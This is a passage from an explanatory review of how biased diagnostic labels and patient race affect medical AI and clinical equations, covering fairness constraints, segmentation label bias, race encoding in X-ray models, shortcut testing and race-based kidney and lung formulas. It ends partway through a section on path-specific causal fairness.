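A fairness constraint can also help, because under some conditions it cancels the effect of biased labels. Suppose the model in the example is the most accurate one possible, and all 240 patients it flags in each group have the same two-in-three chance of being ill. Under random misses, 120 of the 240 flagged patients in B are recorded as ill and 120 as healthy. Flagging none of them would therefore produce as many recorded errors as flagging all of them. If doctors missed a few more ill patients, flagging nobody in group B would produce the fewest recorded errors, and standard training would lead to a model that does so.

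Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that flags nobody in B has a sensitivity of zero there and would have to flag nobody in A either. Group A's flags cover 160 ill and 80 healthy patients, so removing them would add a net 80 recorded errors. Training therefore keeps the flags in both groups. Equalized odds works differently, because the most accurate model has apparent false positive rates of 10% and 14.1% and so fails the constraint.

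Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a general version of this result. Let r be group B's share of all patients, η the chance that the most accurate model is wrong about a patient, and ν the chance that an ill patient in B has a "healthy" label. If no patients are missing from the data, training under equal opportunity recovers the most accurate model when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

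The first term measures how strongly group A's correct labels pull training towards the right answer, and the second measures the contribution of B's labels, which can be negative. If B makes up no more than a third of the patients and η is below a quarter, the condition holds for any ν below 1, however many diagnoses doctors miss. The full theorem also covers cases where ill or healthy patients from group B are missing from the data.

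Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that the theorem's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also explained that the method works because random misses multiply every recorded risk in B by 1 − ν. This lowers the risks but keeps patients in the same order, so a different threshold for B can correct for the misses. Blum and Stangl had dismissed demographic parity, but Sharma and Deshpande found exact conditions under which it also recovers the best model. It would do so in the example, where the best model flags 24% of each group.

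The results depend on several assumptions, and clinical data meet few of them.

| Assumption | Do clinical data meet it? |
|---|---|
| Group A's labels are correct | Rarely. Oximeters also miss low oxygen in White patients, only less often. |
| The groups are equally ill, and the best model flags the same share of each | Often not. Lung cancer and multiple sclerosis are two exceptions among many. |
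| The best model is equally likely to be wrong about any patient | No. Some patients are much harder to diagnose than others. |
| Doctors miss ill patients in group B at random | Unlikely, since they order tests for patients who look ill to them. |
| No healthy patient in group B has an "ill" label | Roughly, if an accurate test defines the disease. Less so if diagnosis rests on judgement. |
| The data are unlimited, and the model can use or infer the patient's group | The first part never holds, and small groups are usually the ones at issue. |

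Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumption about errors. In one extension, the chance of error can vary between patients as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half. This extension covers the worked example. In another, they allow any distribution of patients but let the ideal model make no prediction for uncertain cases, and they guarantee recovery only for the rest. They still assume that the most accurate model satisfies equal opportunity on correct data. If it doesn't, for instance because the disease is harder to detect in one group, the constraint excludes the model the developers want.

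In the main theorems, the "best" model is the one that makes the fewest total errors, which implies flagging patients whose risk is above 50%. Clinics seldom use so high a threshold. Surgeons using the ovarian tumour model ADNEX act at 10%, and lung screening starts at 2%, because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. A constraint that recovers the "best" model may therefore produce one that no clinic would use.

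Equal opportunity can also stop working after repeated training. In the worked example, it fails once doctors miss half of B's ill patients. If each new version of the model led doctors to miss another quarter of the remaining diagnoses, the share missed would rise from 25% to 44% and then to 58%, passing that limit in the third round. Sharma and Deshpande derive similar limits for bias that builds up over time, and they acknowledge that their models of bias are too simple to represent real historical and social biases.

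The theorems show that accuracy and fairness need not conflict when the labels are biased, and that the choice of constraint matters. But a hospital would have to know a lot about its missed diagnoses before it could rely on the theorems.

### The "no fair lunch" argument

A hospital cannot tell from its records alone whether doctors missed more cases in one group. Suppose its audit finds 200 recorded cases and a 10% false positive rate in group A, and 150 recorded cases and a 14.1% false positive rate in group B. Both groups may have 200 ill patients, with doctors having missed 50 at random in B. Or B may have only 150 ill patients, and the model raises too many false alarms there. Either explanation would produce the same records. Flagging fewer patients in B would harm ill patients under the first explanation, but spare healthy people needless tests under the second.

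Correcting the labels by reweighting has the same problem. Blum and Stangl give a formula for reweighting B's recorded cases until the illness rates match, and in this example each case would count 1.42 times. If B really has 150 ill patients, the extra weight adds about 62 cases that never existed. Jiang and Nachum (2019) offer a more general reweighting method in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* and prove that it is equivalent to training on the true labels. The proof assumes that the true labels satisfy the developer's chosen fairness criterion, and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the bias allows. A developer who chooses demographic parity therefore assumes that the disease is equally common in every group.

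Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, turn this difficulty into a general argument they call "no fair lunch". They define the fairest model as the one that would perform best in a population like the one in the data but without the unfair influences on it. Under this definition, fairness is a problem of distribution shift, in which a model learns from one population and has to work in another, which may be hypothetical.

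Next, someone has to decide which influences are unfair. Jones and Glocker describe three ways in which group membership can become linked to the labels in medical images:

- The disease can look different. If clinics in one area refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics elsewhere, their scans show more advanced disease.
- The disease can be more common in one group, for example because its members have had worse access to care.
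- The labelling can differ. If a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, it may make more mistakes with reports in some languages.

Most people would want a model to ignore labelling errors. But a doctor may need to know that a disease is more common in one group, even if the difference has an unjust cause. Statistical methods can't determine which differences a model should reflect.

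The third premise is that no one can tell from the data which causes are at work. Jones and Glocker argue that for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well, where a given metric or correction is appropriate under one account and inappropriate under the other. The two explanations for group B are a small example. Finally, no model can perform perfectly in every population where someone might use it. Every method for measuring or reducing bias therefore relies on assumptions about how the data arose, including ethical ones, whether or not its developers state them.

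The crucial premise is the one about opposing accounts, and it applies only to a fixed set of records. A hospital can collect new data. If it tested a random sample of undiagnosed patients in B and found that about 6% were ill, it would have strong evidence for the 50 missed cases (50 of 850 is 5.9%). Arterial samples exposed the fault in oximeters in a similar way. So the argument implies that another fairness metric calculated from the same labels cannot settle the dispute, not that bias is undetectable.

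Even if new tests made every label correct, a hospital would still have to decide whether to preserve a difference in disease rates that stems from poor housing or late referral. Jones and Glocker accept that a standard set of corrections might suit a field whose datasets all have the same causal structure, but they doubt that medical imaging is such a field. Researchers can avoid the problem in experiments by adding the bias themselves. Jones and Glocker did this by mislabelling 25% of one group's positive cases, and they kept the original labels to check against, which a hospital does not have.

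### Biased outlines in medical scans

Some image datasets come close to this experimental ideal because they contain two sets of labels. A segmentation model outlines a structure in a scan, such as a tumour, so its label is an outline rather than a yes or no. Experts take a long time to draw outlines, so many datasets include outlines drawn by another program. Researchers compare two outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

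Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients, each with an expert outline and a machine outline of the tumour. The machine outlines were less accurate for younger women. When the researchers judged a model against the expert outlines, its average Dice score was 0.040 lower for women of about 40 and under than for those of about 55 and over. When they judged the same model against the machine outlines, the gap was 0.056, or 40% larger. They call this the "biased ruler" effect.

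A model trained on the machine outlines and judged against the experts' outlines had a gap of 0.066, about 66% wider than the gap for the model trained on expert outlines. Here the biased labels made the model less fair and also misled the audit.

A gap of 0.040 remained after training and testing on expert outlines, so faulty labels did not explain the whole disparity. Giving each age group the same number of difficult cases barely changed the gap (0.036). The researchers conclude that younger women's tumours are harder to outline. They also report that replacing some of the good expert labels with machine ones made no meaningful difference, but this conclusion is too strong. When they replaced older women's labels, the gap rose to 0.057, an increase about as large as the one from the "biased ruler". The test was also weak because they replaced only labels where the machine's outline was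 already good.

Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) found a different distortion in *False Confidence*, a study of neck scans. They scored one model's outlines for 76 scans against expert labels, then against labels from a second model trained on some of the same expert labels. The average Dice score rose from 0.897 to 0.973 because the two models made similar mistakes. Of 63 statistical tests for differences between groups, none was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the second model's labels, all for age.

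The age gap had shrunk from 0.027 to 0.006 on the Dice scale. But scores within each age group varied only about a quarter as much as before, so even a tiny difference was statistically significant. Juni and colleagues think the age difference is real, reflects wear in older spines and is too small to matter clinically. They recommend that auditors report the size of a gap along with its significance, and state who or what drew the reference outlines. Their evidence comes from one hospital and a model that did well for everyone, so they could not tell how machine labels would affect a harder task.

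In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) controlled the bias by taking photographs of faces with accurate outlines and shrinking the outlines for a chosen share of the women. They measured accuracy as the area where two outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover. Raising the share of altered outlines from 50% to 75% made the model look fairer in the audit, where the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points. Measured against the original outlines, the gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

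The researchers also looked for biased labels without using the correct ones. They trained models on part of the data and counted the places in the remaining images where a model's confident prediction differed from the label. With half of the women's outlines altered, the estimated error rate was 15.0% for women and about 3% for men, so the method identified the right group. The signal weakened when they altered every woman's outline, because the model had learned to reproduce the error. The most consistent bias is therefore the hardest to find with this method. On real photographs of skin lesions, the estimated rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers had added any bias, and the method could not distinguish poor labels from harder images.

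To correct the bias, they built a model that learns each group's outlining style and then applies the more reliable group's style to everyone. The table compares this model with standard training and with training that penalizes unequal results. It lists the gaps between groups in percentage points, measured against the better outlines.

| Images | Standard training | Fairness penalties | One group's style for everyone |
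|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, half of women's outlines altered | 5.5 | 5.6 to 5.8 | 0.5 |
| Skin lesions, half of darker-skin labels reassigned to looser annotators | 19.6 | 13.1 to 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Cells under a microscope | 4.4 | 3.4 to 3.6 | 3.6 |

The fairness penalties did not narrow the gap for faces. For skin lesions, they narrowed it by about a third but lowered average accuracy from 81.7% to just under 80%, whereas the new method raised accuracy to 85.8%. For cells, where the bias was slight, the penalties worked as well as the new method. When every woman's outline was altered, the new method cut the gap from 21.0 points to 8.9, so more than a third of it remained even in an artificial test.

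This success may not extend to missed diagnoses. An outline that is too tight is wrong in the same way all the way round, and a model can learn from men's faces where the edge of a face should be. But if doctors overlook a form of heart disease that occurs mainly in women, men's records contain few examples for a model to learn from. The method also needs a group with better labels, and someone has to identify it. Parikh, Frank and colleagues tried letting the program pick the group whose labels it fitted most easily, but this left a gap of 16.1 points when every woman's outline was altered. A group may also be easy to fit because its images are simpler, so they advise having an expert inspect the labels before choosing the group.

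## How models learn group membership without being told it

If doctors miss more diagnoses in one group, a model can repeat the error for that group alone only if it can distinguish the groups. Image models usually receive only the scan, with no field for race or sex, but researchers have shown that neural networks can still infer group membership from it. Showing that race biases their diagnoses takes more evidence, because that conclusion combines four separate claims that each need their own test.

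| Claim | Test that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The input contains group information | Train a model to predict the group from the input, and check it on new patients |
| The representation encodes it | Freeze the disease model, and train a second model to predict the group from its representation |
| The prediction uses it | Change how strongly the representation encodes the group, and see whether the disease predictions change |
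| The use harms someone | Compare errors, or better still patients' care, with and without that use, judged by labels that are correct in every group |

For a model that receives only an image, each claim in the table requires the ones above it to be true but does not follow from them. A network may discard information that the image contains, or its last layer may not use information that the representation encodes. Even when a model uses group membership, this may help patients. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that melanoma is more common in lighter skin and keloid scarring in darker skin, so a model that did not use such differences might perform worse.

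### Race in medical images

Radiologists have generally believed they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. On datasets the networks had not trained on, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

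The researchers then ruled out several explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The information was also spread across the image. A ninth of an X-ray was usually enough for almost the same performance, and prediction stayed better than chance when the researchers shrank the images to 4 × 4 pixels. They saw an enormous risk for every use of AI in medical imaging, although their experiments show what images contain, not how a disease model uses that information.

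Part of the signal may come from how hospitals take X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues assumed that the hospitals behind two of their chest X-ray datasets had imaged patients of all races by the same process. Later work makes that assumption less safe. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness in CXR Diagnosis* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Lotter (2024) identified technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the X-ray, as major contributors to a network's ability to detect race. Position often depends on health, since staff X-ray patients who cannot stand in bed, with a portable machine. A network may therefore predict race partly from signs of how ill a patient was or which machine was available.

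Other scans give different results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but predicted race less well, and their race predictions generalised poorly. The paper attributes the models' limited success with race to known differences between the racial groups in the data, which the models could detect in place of race.

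### What a disease model encodes

Gichoya and colleagues also predicted race from the representations of networks trained only to detect disease. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined what such a result proves. They replaced the last layer of a disease detection model and trained only the new layer to predict race. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group.

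They then repeated the test on networks that had little or no opportunity to learn a racial shortcut. A disease model trained only on White patients reached 0.77 to 0.79, as did a network trained on everyday photographs and no X-rays. An untrained network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. Evidently, a new last layer can learn to predict race from almost any detailed summary of an X-ray. Glocker and colleagues compare the procedure to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, so a negative result would rule out the use of race, but a positive one doesn't confirm it.

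A model can encode race without using it. Suppose its representation has only two numbers. The first, z₁, rises with fluid around the lungs, and the second, z₂, differs by race. If the last layer calculates the disease score as 1 × z₁ + 0 × z₂, race has no effect on the score, even though z₂ predicts race. If the weights are instead 1 and 0.5, race shifts the score.

To see which case was closer to reality, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its representation separated patients by disease mainly along one direction and by sex and race along others, much like z₁ and z₂. Its average AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of the new layer on the ordinary disease model, so training for disease alone had left much of the racial information unused. The researchers found no strong evidence that the ordinary model used race, but they did find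 some statistical association between race and the model's scores, and they warn that their methods could miss weak links.

Some of the racial gaps in the model's errors came from the choice of test patients. On CheXpert, the model wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients who had a finding, against a target of 20% for all patients. When the researchers resampled the test set so that the groups matched in age and disease prevalence, the rate fell to 20%. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with a sensitivity of 72% for Black patients and 78% for White patients. Resampling cannot correct wrong labels, so missed diagnoses may explain part of that gap.

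### Subgroup separability

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain when a model will repeat a bias against one group. Subgroup separability is the ease with which a classifier can identify a patient's group from the image. Let x be the image, y the recorded diagnosis and a the group. The law of total probability gives

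p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x).

p(y | x, a) is the chance that a patient in group a with this image has a recorded diagnosis. p(a | x) is the chance that a patient with this image belongs to group a, and it measures separability. Standard training pushes a model towards p(y | x) as found in the training data, including any label errors.

Suppose an X-ray shows signs that indicate a 60% chance of disease in either group, but doctors miss a quarter of group B's cases at random. Among patients with such X-rays, the records show disease in 60% of group A and 45% of group B. If the image identifies the group with certainty, the model that best fits these records predicts a 60% risk for patients in A and 45% for patients in B. At a threshold of 50%, it flags only the patients in A.

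If the image contains no information about the group, p(a | x) is the group's share of all patients, and everyone with this X-ray gets the same score. When B makes up 30% of patients, that score is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% = 55.5%, so the model flags patients in both groups, and B benefits from A's correct labels. When B makes up 80%, the score is 48% and the model flags neither group. An audit that compares groups would not detect this failure, because it affects both equally.

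Jones and colleagues measured separability for eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute by training networks to predict the group. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Images | Sex | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the eye | 0.64 | 0.81 | |
| Skin (two datasets) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

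For each combination, they relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They then trained ten disease models on these labels and ten on the original labels, and tested all twenty against the original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, the mislabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. One exception was sex in the MIMIC X-rays, where changing only women's labels also significantly reduced accuracy for men. The researchers believe the model had learned separate rules for men and women, which left less data for each.

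Models trained on the altered labels also encoded the group more strongly when it was easier to identify from the images. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship of this kind, which suggests that biased labels make encoding group membership useful for prediction.

The experiment's results fit the theory, but all six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are images of eyes or skin. The type of image or the size of the dataset could therefore explain part of the difference.

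Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* by using only mammograms and a single task, deciding whether breast tissue is dense. They grouped the images by the maker of the machine, which a network could identify perfectly (AUROC 1.00). For comparison, they assigned images to three groups at random, which a network could not tell apart (0.50). In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories as not dense. They then set a threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 10%, using either correct labels or labels with the same errors. The table shows the sensitivity in the mislabelled group.

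| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No mislabelling | Threshold set on correct labels | Threshold set on biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 3% | 92% | 75% | 73% |
| GE | 8% | 91% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic | 89% | 92% | 90% | 52% |
| Random group | 33% | 92% | 91% | 83% |

When the mislabelled group was small and easy to identify, that group lost many correct detections while the other groups' sensitivity hardly fell. When the mislabelled group was random, setting the threshold on correct labels prevented almost all the loss, while setting it on biased labels spread the loss evenly over all three groups. Mislabelling Hologic's images and then setting the threshold on biased labels gave the worst result. Wrongly labelled images count as false alarms, like the missed diagnoses in the earlier audit example, and a threshold high enough to hold the apparent false-alarm rate to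 10% loses many correct detections. Machine makers are not patient groups, and Stanley and colleagues call for the same test on social and demographic groups.

### Shortcut testing

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) give an example in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung were taken after treatment, when the patient already had a chest drain. A model that learns to rely on the drain does worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

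A model's use of age or race is harder to classify as a shortcut than its use of a chest drain, because age and race may be related to the risk of disease. Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of such an attribute as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving the model's performance. They let the user decide how much improvement is considerable.

Their method, shortcut testing, varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as age and measures how fairness changes. They build a network that predicts both disease and age from one representation. During training, they multiply the age task's influence on the representation by a chosen number. A positive number makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one removes information about age. They train 125 models, five at each of 25 settings. For each model, they measure how well a new last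 layer can predict age, and how much sensitivity and the false positive rate vary with age. If the models that encode age more strongly are also consistently less fair, the encoding is probably causing the unfairness.

The table shows the rank correlation between the two, where a positive number means that stronger encoding went with less fairness.

| Condition | Attribute | Training data | Correlation |
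|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Age | Original | 0.22 |
| Pleural effusion | Age | Altered so that ill patients were 11 years older on average | 0.67 |
| Pleural effusion | Age | Balanced by age | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart | Race | Original | 0.47 |
| Acne | Age | Original | 0.18 (not significant) |

Encoding alone is a poor guide to harm. Brown and colleagues compared effusion models that encoded age about equally, with age predictions off by 8.5 to 9.5 years on average. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patients' age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% per decade after training on the altered data.

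Brown and colleagues tested whether a model used age as a shortcut for predicting acne. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive in older patients. Changing the encoding of age had no systematic effect on fairness, so they conclude that the unfairness had another cause. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the acne correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.07) is close to the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that they accept as evidence of a weak shortcut for effusion. Even a clear correlation would not isolate the effect of age, because removing age from a representation may also remove signs of disease that vary with age.

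For enlarged hearts, some of the models were fairer than the original and just as accurate. A developer could use one of those without knowing why it was fairer.

### Taking race out of the image or the model

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separately measured the encoding of patient characteristics, their use by classifiers, and performance gaps. They trained simple classifiers to detect ten findings from the frozen representations of six foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic, retrained the classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

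Sex was the most strongly encoded characteristic, with an AUROC of 0.94, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by less than 0.001. Race was encoded at 0.83, and removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.0015. Heart failure was encoded less strongly, at 0.77, but removing it reduced diagnostic AUROC by 0.018, the most of any characteristic. The association between a characteristic and a finding in the hospital's records explained about half the variation in these reductions.

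The difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUROC averaged 0.071, and removing race reduced it only to 0.070. This result follows partly from the method. Subtracting what race predicts shifts everyone in a racial group by the same amount, so a given linear classifier still ranks the patients within that group in the same order, and only retraining can change the group's AUROC. The shift can still change error rates at a shared threshold. Brown and colleagues measured those error rates when they found a racial shortcut for enlarged hearts, so the two findings are compatible.

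The 0.071 figure also overstates any consistent disadvantage. Averaged over findings, the groups' AUROCs ranged from 0.752 to 0.767, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of the larger figure to chance variation in small groups. They also acknowledge that they removed only linear information. A more flexible network could still predict race from the altered representations with an AUROC of 0.91, and a more flexible disease classifier might use the information that remained.

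Sutariya and Petersen tried changing the image instead, training disease models on X-rays either cropped to a box around the lungs or masked to show little besides the lungs. The table shows the results on data from a different hospital system.

| Images | AUROC for predicting race | AUROC for diagnosis | Average racial difference in diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
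| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping to reduce racial shortcut learning, but they did not test whether any of the models used race. Masking removed the most racial information but did not narrow the gap. On new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, cropping reduced neither the encoding of race nor the gap.

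### Encoding that comes from the disease

A representation can reveal a patient's group even if it contains nothing except signs of disease, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* For example, suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and a perfect detector reduces each X-ray to a single number, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Guessing that patients with a 1 belong to A is more accurate than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. The detector therefore encodes group membership by the usual test, even though it diagnoses every patient correctly.

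In a hospital where 20% of each group is ill, the same detector would score 0.50. Parikh and colleagues therefore stress that encoding depends on the patients in the test as well as on the model. Differences in the disease itself can also make group membership predictable. If one group's patients tend to arrive with more advanced disease, a representation that records severity will help to predict the group. Methods that erase group information from a representation therefore risk erasing information about severity, which a doctor would want to keep.

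The same mechanism complicates comparisons between models. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* links the encoding of demographic attributes to fairness gaps, but a disease that is more common in one group can produce both the encoding and the gaps.

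## Removing race from the inputs

Many clinical tools take race as a separate input that a developer can delete, whereas racial information is hard to remove from an X-ray. Most of these tools are short equations that predate machine learning. Since about 2020, hospitals and medical societies have rewritten several of them without race, so there is now some evidence of how removing it affects patients as well as predictions.

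### How race entered the equations

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. To build the estimate, researchers measure GFR directly in a sample of people and use regression to find the formula that best predicts it from creatinine, age and sex. If Black participants have a higher measured GFR on average than others with the same creatinine, age and sex, adding a term for race improves the fit. The regression does not explain the difference. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers conjectured that Black Americans had more muscle, which produces creatinine.

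The equation that a research group called CKD-EPI published in 2009 has a race term of 1.159, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*. For a man with raised creatinine, it is

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, this gives a GFR of 17.9 if he is White and 20.8 if he is Black. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below 20. The White man therefore qualifies at once, while a Black man with the same creatinine has to wait until it rises to about 3.6.

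A spirometer measures how much air a patient can breathe out, and its software compares this with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same height, age, sex and race. In the nineteenth century, the plantation physician Samuel Cartwright measured lung function about 20% lower in Black people than in White people and took this as proof that Black people were fit for slavery. Horsfall and colleagues trace the modern race adjustment to a 1974 study of asbestos workers, which reported a 13% difference without properly accounting for living and working conditions. Manufacturers built versions of that figure into spirometers worldwide.

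Suppose the expected amount is 4.0 litres and a Black patient breathes out 3.0. That is 75% of the expected amount, which counts as impaired under a traditional cut-off of 80%. If the software lowers the expected amount by 13%, to 3.48 litres, the same breath is 86% of the expected amount, and the patient's lungs look normal.

A race term can also reflect who reached hospital. The American Heart Association's score for patients admitted with heart failure gives Black patients a lower risk of dying because they died at a lower rate in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest one possible reason. Patients who have already seen a cardiologist at the hospital are much more likely to be admitted to its cardiology service, and Black patients are less likely to have seen one, so the Black patients in the data may have had unusually good access to care. In a hospital that serves poorer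 patients, the score could understate Black patients' risk and make them less likely to receive intensive care.

### The case for leaving race out

A model satisfies fairness through unawareness if it does not receive the patient's group as an input. Two patients who differ only in their recorded race then get the same score. Anyone can check whether a model meets this criterion by reading its list of inputs, but a model can meet it with any pattern of errors.

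Supporters of removal question both the biological meaning of race and the way it is recorded. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes race as a socio-political system of categories that has no biological basis and matches genetic ancestry poorly. The recorded category can also be arbitrary. At one hospital lung laboratory, patients reported their own race or a technician inferred it, according to *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*. A technician's guess could therefore determine whether a patient's lung function was classified as normal.

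Their second argument is that a race term misrepresents the effects of inequality as biological differences. Malnutrition, poor housing and polluted air can damage the lungs. If they have damaged Black patients' lungs more often, software that sets a lower normal range for Black patients classifies part of that damage as healthy. Horsfall and colleagues argue that this also draws attention away from causes that doctors and governments could address.

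Supporters also point to delayed care. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Their estimated GFR fell below 20 significantly sooner without the race term. Dropping a multiplier above 1 must lower every Black patient's result, so the timing alone does not show which estimate was right. But the commonly used estimates also did not match the researchers' direct measurements well.

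### The case for race-aware prediction

People can support keeping race in some models without believing that it causes disease. Coots and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for things the data lack, such as income, exposure to carcinogens and access to care. Without race, a model averages over groups whose risks differ. Suppose that at a given age and weight, the risk of diabetes is 3% in one group and 1% in everyone else, and the higher-risk group makes up a tenth of patients. A race-blind model gives all these patients a risk of 1.2%. If the threshold for a blood test is 1.5%, none of them gets one, even though the risk in the first group is twice the threshold.

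Coots and colleagues tested this on about 18,000 adults from a national American health survey. They trained two simple models to predict diabetes from age and body-mass index, one of which also used race. The model without race was badly miscalibrated. It underestimated the risk of Asian patients, so some who needed a blood test would not have been offered one. It also overestimated the risk of White patients, some of whom would have had an unnecessary test.

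Other results from the same study favour leaving race out. The two models gave 94% of people the same advice. The researchers set a fixed cost for each test and a fixed benefit for each case found, then measured how much better each model was than testing nobody. The race-aware model did only 0.2% better than the race-blind one. Most people whose advice changed had a risk close to 1.5%, where the expected benefit of a test is about equal to its cost. Coots and colleagues did not quantify the harms of using race, such as stigma, and a 0.2% gain is little to weigh against them.

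This reassurance applies to a blood test that anyone can have. The threshold matters a great deal to a kidney patient just above the cutoff for a transplant, because each month that doesn't count as waiting time sets them back in the queue.

Coots and colleagues defend the original race term in the kidney equation. They argue that it was included to make estimates correct on average in both groups, and that many hospitals made Black patients look sicker than they were by reporting the White value for everyone, which could lead to overtreatment. This position fits poorly with the mismatch that Zelnick and colleagues found, although an equation can be right on average for a group and still wrong for many of its members.

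CKD-EPI's 2021 replacement refits the whole equation without race, rather than just deleting the race term, and gives the 60-year-old man an estimate of 19.2 whatever his race. That is lower than before for a Black man, while a White man with the same blood test now looks slightly healthier. A version that also uses cystatin C, another blood marker, is better calibrated in both groups. GLI Global, the new standard for lung tests, is a similar compromise. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that it is a weighted average of the old race-specific equations, and that "race-neutral" means only that nobody uses race to choose between them.

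### Routes from group to prediction

When race is removed from a model's inputs, variables that vary with race, such as insurance status and patterns of illness, still carry information about it, and the model can put more weight on them. The care programme's cost algorithm did not use race as an input, yet it ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients. Developers sometimes include such a proxy deliberately. PREVENT, a heart risk calculator that omits race, includes a deprivation index based on the patient's postcode, and its developers report good calibration for Black patients.

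Under path-specific causal fairness, developers decide which routes from group to prediction are acceptable and try to block only the others. For example, a developer might let a model use symptoms that differ between men and women but forbid it to treat a man and a woman with identical records differently. In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) sort the variables as follows. G is the patient's group and D is the model's flag, as before. W is the clinical record, including diagnoses, drugs and test results. Z covers other demographic facts, earlier illnesses and how often the patient uses health care.

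Write D(g, W(h)) for the flag a patient would get if their group were g and their record were what it would have been in group h. The difference between groups 0 and 1 then splits into two effects:

- Direct effect: P[D(1, W(0)) = 1] − P[D(0, W(0)) = 1], which changes the group and keeps the record.
- Indirect effect: P[D(1, W(1)) = 1] − P[D(1, W(0)) = 1], which keeps the group and changes the record.

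A third, "spurious" effect comes from Z, for example when one group sees doctors less often. The researchers estimate all three effects in the hospital's data and again in an ordinary model's flags. They choose which effects to reduce and try several methods. The table shows the direct effects for four diseases, using data from an urban academic medical centre and, for schizophrenia, American Medicaid insurance claims. The last two columns give the most accurate method that left no significant direct effect, and the highest AUROC that any method reached.

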